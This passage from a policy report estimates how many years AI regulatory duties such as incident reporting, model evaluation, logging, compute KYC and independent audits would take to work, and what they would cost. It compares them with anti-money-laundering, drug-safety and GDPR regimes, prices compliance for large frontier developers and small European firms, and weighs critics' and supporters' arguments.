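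A weak point in the Illinois act is that it does not require the officials who receive the redacted report to read it or respond to a bad one. The federal draft would instead have the licensing body review audit results and refer serious matters to the Attorney General for enforcement.

Auditors can find a developer's omissions, but someone also has to check the auditors' work. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of American public companies. Its inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board often picks riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Financial auditing has had licences and detailed standards for generations, whereas AI auditors will have no state register until 2029. Even then, California will be able to investigate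 alleged misconduct but will not have to inspect audits routinely.

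## How long would it take, and what would it cost?

Each of the five AI duties would probably take two to five years to work properly after a government adopts it. Together they would cost a large frontier developer about $20 million a year, well under 1% of revenue for the biggest companies. A small European firm with one high-risk product could spend 3% to 4% of its revenue on compliance in the first year. These estimates use a reference class, meaning they start from how long comparable duties took and then adjust for how AI differs.

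### What the older regimes suggest

The table counts years from the starting year of each regime.

| Regime | Rules apply | Common format | First major enforcement | Researchers measure results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-money-laundering (1970) | 2 | 26 (one SAR form, 1996) | 15 (Bank of Boston, 1985) | 46 (Europol's estimate of recoveries, 2016) |
| Drug safety (1964) | 0 | 26 on paper, 33 electronically | 20 (SmithKline, 1984) | 42 (review of under-reporting, 2006) |
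| GDPR (2016) | 2 | None after 10 | 3 (Google, 2019) | 4 (study of cookie consent, 2020) |

The British Yellow Card scheme relied on voluntary reports from doctors, so the enforcement date for drug safety comes from the United States. In 1984 the drug company SmithKline Beckman pleaded guilty there to failing to report liver damage from its blood-pressure medicine Selacryn.

The date rules start to apply is a poor guide to progress because legislators choose it. Most of the delay came later, while officials agreed on a form and learned to use the information they received. GDPR led to its first large fine much sooner than the anti-money-laundering and drug-safety rules did, partly because data protection authorities already existed under the 1995 directive. Researchers could also measure its effects quickly, since anyone with a browser can count cookie pop-ups. Outsiders cannot observe a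 developer's internal network, so the effects of AI duties will probably take longer to measure.

The table also leaves out failures. Congress created a register of company owners that the Treasury later mostly abolished, and the 2021 order on identity checks at cloud providers still has no final rule. Estimates based only on rules that survived will be too optimistic.

### Adjusting for AI

The state laws cover a handful of developers, while the banking rules cover thousands of banks. One very large bank had to train about 4,000 employees for a single rule, but a developer might need to train a few dozen, and an official could visit every covered company within a month. Having so few companies should save the most time where earlier rules were delayed by the need to reach many firms. The EU's rules for high-risk systems don't have this advantage because they apply to many small companies.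 Having so few developers also leaves auditors dependent on a few clients, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that other professions often see a threat to an auditor's independence when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees.

AI has no agreed unit of harm. Banks count dollars, and drug regulators agreed on a definition of a "serious" reaction 30 years after the first Yellow Cards. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) explains that in most product-safety work, a manufacturer rates each hazard by its severity and likelihood, then looks up the combination in a grid. That works for cuts and burns, but the AI Act adds harms to fundamental rights, of which the EU's charter lists fifty, and nobody has agreed how to rate them. European standards bodies were reluctant to try because they felt they lacked the authority. The paper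 suggests that the Commission set figures itself, such as requiring an investigation when hiring software scores two groups 20% apart. Until someone does this, the duties that depend on severity will need an extra year or two. KYC checks will not need the extra time, because chip-hours are already a clear unit.

Developers also replace their models within months. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes certificates that lapse when a model changes materially, but adds that there is no consensus on how large a change should count. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that no amount of manual work could keep future systems compliant and that software will have to do the checking. This seems too pessimistic for the state laws, which mostly regulate a company's procedures, because procedures change more slowly than models. Still, each new model requires another round of tests, so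 fast replacement raises both the yearly cost and the time needed.

### Can AI do the compliance work?

Banks have the most experience using AI agents for compliance work. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says its AI agents halve the time needed to research fraud and money-laundering alerts (Crosman 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The payments company Alviere tested an agent from the software vendor Hawk on alerts that Alviere's analysts had already judged. According to FinTech Global's *Hawk’s AI agent matches analyst accuracy in AML reviews*, the agent escalated every alert the analysts had confirmed and recommended closing 98% of those they had dismissed. The test treated the analysts' decisions as correct, so it could not reveal any crimes they had missed.

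Research systems show similar gains. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes software that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. The share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% under the bank's old rules to more than 89%. But a language model on its own can do badly. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) compares how well systems choose which alerts to escalate, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false positives. A language model without access to supporting evidence scored 0.41, an older type of neural network 0.56, and a language model that had to retrieve evidence and pass checks 0.62.

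The gains in drug safety look smaller. *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* (Benaïche, Billaut-Laden and colleagues, 2025) measured the time staff at the French branch of the drug company Bayer spent on 122 letters asking patients and doctors for more details about a case. Staff took about 22 minutes per letter without the tool and 17 with it, a saving of 23.3% after adjusting for other factors. This would amount to about 11 working days a year, though only three people took part. Recipients replied to 42% of the letters prepared without the tool and 36% of those prepared with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

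FDA scientists Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider evidence in *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* They concluded that software can increasingly check reports for missing facts and find duplicates, but that experts must still judge whether a drug caused a reaction. In their test, a small model trained to extract safety information did so better than Llama-4, a general-purpose model without that training. AI has improved a great deal since Llama-4 came out in 2025, so a newer general-purpose model would probably narrow or reverse that gap.

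It seems reasonable to assume that AI can halve the time people spend reading, while people keep the final decisions. This would lower costs more than it would shorten the schedule, because legislators would still have to agree on a definition. However, a language model can sort free-text incident reports into categories after they arrive, which may save time by letting officials start comparing cases before every company uses the same form.

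### Years to a working system

The next table gives this report's own estimates. A system counts as working if companies comply routinely, officials can compare what they receive, and someone has checked at least once for omissions. Each row starts from an older duty and applies the adjustments, in years, to reach the middle estimate.

| Duty | Starting point | Few firms | No unit of harm | Fast replacement | AI help | Low | Middle | High |
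|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 4 (SARs, law to first filings) | −1 | +2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | **4** | 8 |
| Model evaluation | 2 (GDPR impact assessments, law to application) | 0 | +2 | +1 | 0 | 2 | **5** | 10 |
| Logs and audit trails | 2 (GDPR records, law to application) | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | **4** | 6 |
| KYC for compute | 2 (owners of corporate bank customers, final rule to compliance) | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 | **2** | 6 |
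| Independent audit | 9 (first SARs to a common manual for examiners) | −5 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 3 | **5** | 10 |

The size of each adjustment is a judgement, so readers who disagree can change it and add up the row again. Logs get an extra year for the missing unit of harm because a company that does not know which harms matter cannot easily decide which events to record. Audits get the largest reduction because American regulators needed years to train examiners for thousands of banks, while Illinois will need only a few audit teams.

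The low estimates assume a simple trigger and no interruptions, while the high ones allow for a failed first attempt. If the states' incident definition did not work and they had to pass a new one, the four-year process would start again, for a total of eight years. The six-year estimate for KYC matches the time between the first consultation on identifying the owners of bank customers and compliance.

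These figures can be checked against dates already in the law. The EU adopted its logging duty in 2024, so the middle estimate gives 2028, shortly after the duty starts to apply in December 2027. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in 2026, which gives 2031, three years after the first audits begin. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that a company that later crosses the thresholds must hire an auditor within 90 days. That is enough time to sign a contract but not to build the controls the auditor will examine.

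### The cost for a large developer

Suppose a developer handles a billion conversations a day and releases four major models a year. A skilled employee costs $2,000 a day, or $440,000 for 220 working days.

1. *Incident desk.* A week has 168 hours, and an employee works about 34 of them after holidays, sickness and training, so one seat that is never empty needs about five people. With one seat for an engineer and one for a manager who can decide whether to report, the desk costs 2 × 5 × $440,000 = $4.4 million.
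2. *Evaluations.* Testing one model for four kinds of risk takes about 400 person-days, or $800,000. An outside evaluation costs about $450,000 more, based on an estimate of €410,201 in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). Four models cost 4 × $1.25 million = $5 million, excluding computing.
3. *Log review.* Under the two-stage review described earlier, staff read 2,000 alerts a day. At ten minutes each and $80 an hour, this costs 2,000 ÷ 6 × $80 × 365 = $9.7 million.
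4. *Audit.* *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the price at $300,000 to $600,000 for the lightest kind of audit, $1 million or more for the next level and several million a year for the most thorough. The model uses $1 million.

| Cost in millions of dollars | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident desk | 2.2 (one seat) | 4.4 (two seats) | 8.8 (four seats) |
| Evaluations | 2.5 (two models) | 5.0 (four models) | 10.0 (eight models) |
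| Log review | 4.9 (AI halves the reading time) | 9.7 | 48.7 (staff read 10,000 records a day) |
| Audit | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| **Total** | **10.1** | **20.1** | **72.5** |
| Share of $500 million revenue | 2.0% | 4.0% | 14.5% |
| Share of $10 billion revenue | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Share of $50 billion revenue | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.15% |

The figures for a company with $500 million in revenue are probably too high, because a company of that size would have fewer users. With a tenth of the conversations, log review would cost about $1 million and the middle total would fall to $11.4 million, or 2.3% of revenue. The small banks GAO studied spent a similar share of their operating expenses on compliance.

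In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that favoured stricter rules, produced a much lower estimate of about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations to comply with an early draft of the EU's rules, or 0.07% of the investment in the model. That cost per model is close to the one used in this report, but the estimate leaves out an incident desk and log review.

The table omits monitoring of models during training and evaluation. No state law requires this monitoring yet, but it could be the largest expense. If training and evaluation cost $500 million a year, monitoring at OpenAI's rate of 20% would add $100 million, five times the middle total.

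What an auditor can learn for a given fee also depends on how much access the company allows. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated auditors with varying amounts of access, data and computing power. For measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, more data and computing power helped more than seeing the model's internal workings. Access mattered most for catching a developer who passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. The models were mostly small, but the result suggests that a bigger audit budget cannot fully replace access if the developer is dishonest.

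Public costs depend mainly on how many companies a law covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites an estimate that handling mandatory cyber incident reports from companies across the country's critical infrastructure would cost the US cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years. For ten AI developers, the 18 incident specialists and nine inspectors estimated earlier would cost about $7 million a year at $250,000 each.

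### The cost for a small firm in Europe

The EU's high-risk rules can cover a firm of ten people that sells recruitment software. The main source on their cost is Renda, Arroyo and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written for the Commission. They listed the tasks that each requirement would create, estimated the hours and multiplied them by wages. For a product that cost €170,000 to develop, they estimated that meeting the five requirements would cost €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost. Human oversight and accuracy testing made up most of that.

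A quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting products, costs far more. Renda and colleagues estimate that one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Their estimate excludes outside legal advice, for which companies reported paying €250 to €1,600 an hour. The table adds 100 hours of this advice at an assumed €400 an hour.

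| First-year cost of one product | Firm that already has a quality system | Firm that has none |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | None | €193,000–330,000 |
| Five requirements | €18,700 | €29,300 |
| Outside certification, if the law requires it | €23,000 | €23,000 |
| Legal advice | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| **Total** | **€82,000** | **€285,000–422,000** |
| Share of €10 million revenue | 0.8% | 2.9–4.2% |
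| Share of €1 million revenue | 8% | 29–42% |

The first column reduces the cost of the five requirements by 36%, Renda and colleagues' allowance for learning and for work that firms would do anyway. In later years, a firm that had to build a quality system would pay about €101,000, or 1% of €10 million in revenue. Results therefore depend heavily on which "small" firm a study chooses. Pellegrino's *The AI Act*, a consultant's article for a small-business association, uses a firm with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue. In the worst case, that firm's first-year cost would be 1.8% of revenue.

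The best-known critic is Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. His *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also estimated that a small firm with €10 million in turnover would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the study assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. On that assumption, the €31 billion falls to about €3 billion. The head of the industry group DIGITALEUROPE nonetheless repeated the original figure in the headline *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026).

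Mueller's figure for a single firm is more credible. CEPS thinks he added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance, a total that a company would pay only if it had no quality system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this cost out of the official assessment because they believed most AI companies already had such a system. That is plausible for makers of medical devices, but much less so for a start-up selling recruitment software. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains that the Commission later proposed letting small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality system, which suggests that the Commission came to see the cost as a problem.

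Compliance can also cost more than predicted. Renda and colleagues cite a 2013 study that expected GDPR to cost the average small firm €3,000 to €7,200 a year. In a 2019 survey of small businesses, 18% had spent more than €50,000.

### Who bears the burden?

Opponents of state AI laws argue that companies will face conflicting rules in different states. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, count more than 1,000 AI-related bills and warn that small companies will not survive the paperwork. They say a simple change to a privacy policy can cost a start-up more than $6,000 in legal fees, and they cite a forecast that Colorado's AI law would lead to the loss of 30,000 jobs. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, from AEI, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, collects estimates for AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions.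 The State Controller's Office alone expected to spend about $3.6 million on it between 2025 and 2028.

Supporters answer that the laws on frontier models exempt small firms. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations at about $100 million, more than an ordinary start-up can pay. Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint for federal rules would also cover only developers that spent at least $100 million in the past year. Supporters add that the largest companies already do much of what the laws require. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers have published commitments to test their models fully, set dates for the tests, and stop deployment or development if safeguards are inadequate. If a company would keep those promises anyway, the law adds much less than $20 million to its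 costs.

Critics and supporters of AI regulation are largely talking about different laws. The Colorado law and AB 1018 regulate automated decisions in areas such as hiring, much as the EU's high-risk rules do, and they can apply to small firms. The California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models barely affect small firms. Critics who cite the automated-decision laws to attack the frontier laws therefore have a weak argument, as do supporters who cite the thresholds in frontier laws to defend AI regulation in general.

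The patchwork costs a frontier developer little, because the rules CSIS compared overlap so much that most of the work carries over. Suppose a developer reported 80 incidents a year and its lawyers spent eight hours at $400 an hour adapting each report for each of two further states. The extra cost would be 80 × 2 × 8 × $400 = $512,000, or 0.1% of the revenue threshold. A small vendor of hiring software could spend a larger share of its revenue. If it needed 100 hours of legal advice at the same rate for each of four states, it would pay $160,000, or 1.6% of $10 million in revenue, before changing its product.

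Official forecasts may not show this difference, because they often assume cheap labour. For California's rules on privacy risk assessments, officials used a blended rate of $56.40 an hour for clerks, compliance officers and lawyers, according to AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*. A large company can get close to that rate with its own staff, but a small one that hires a law firm at $400 an hour would pay about seven times as much for the same work.
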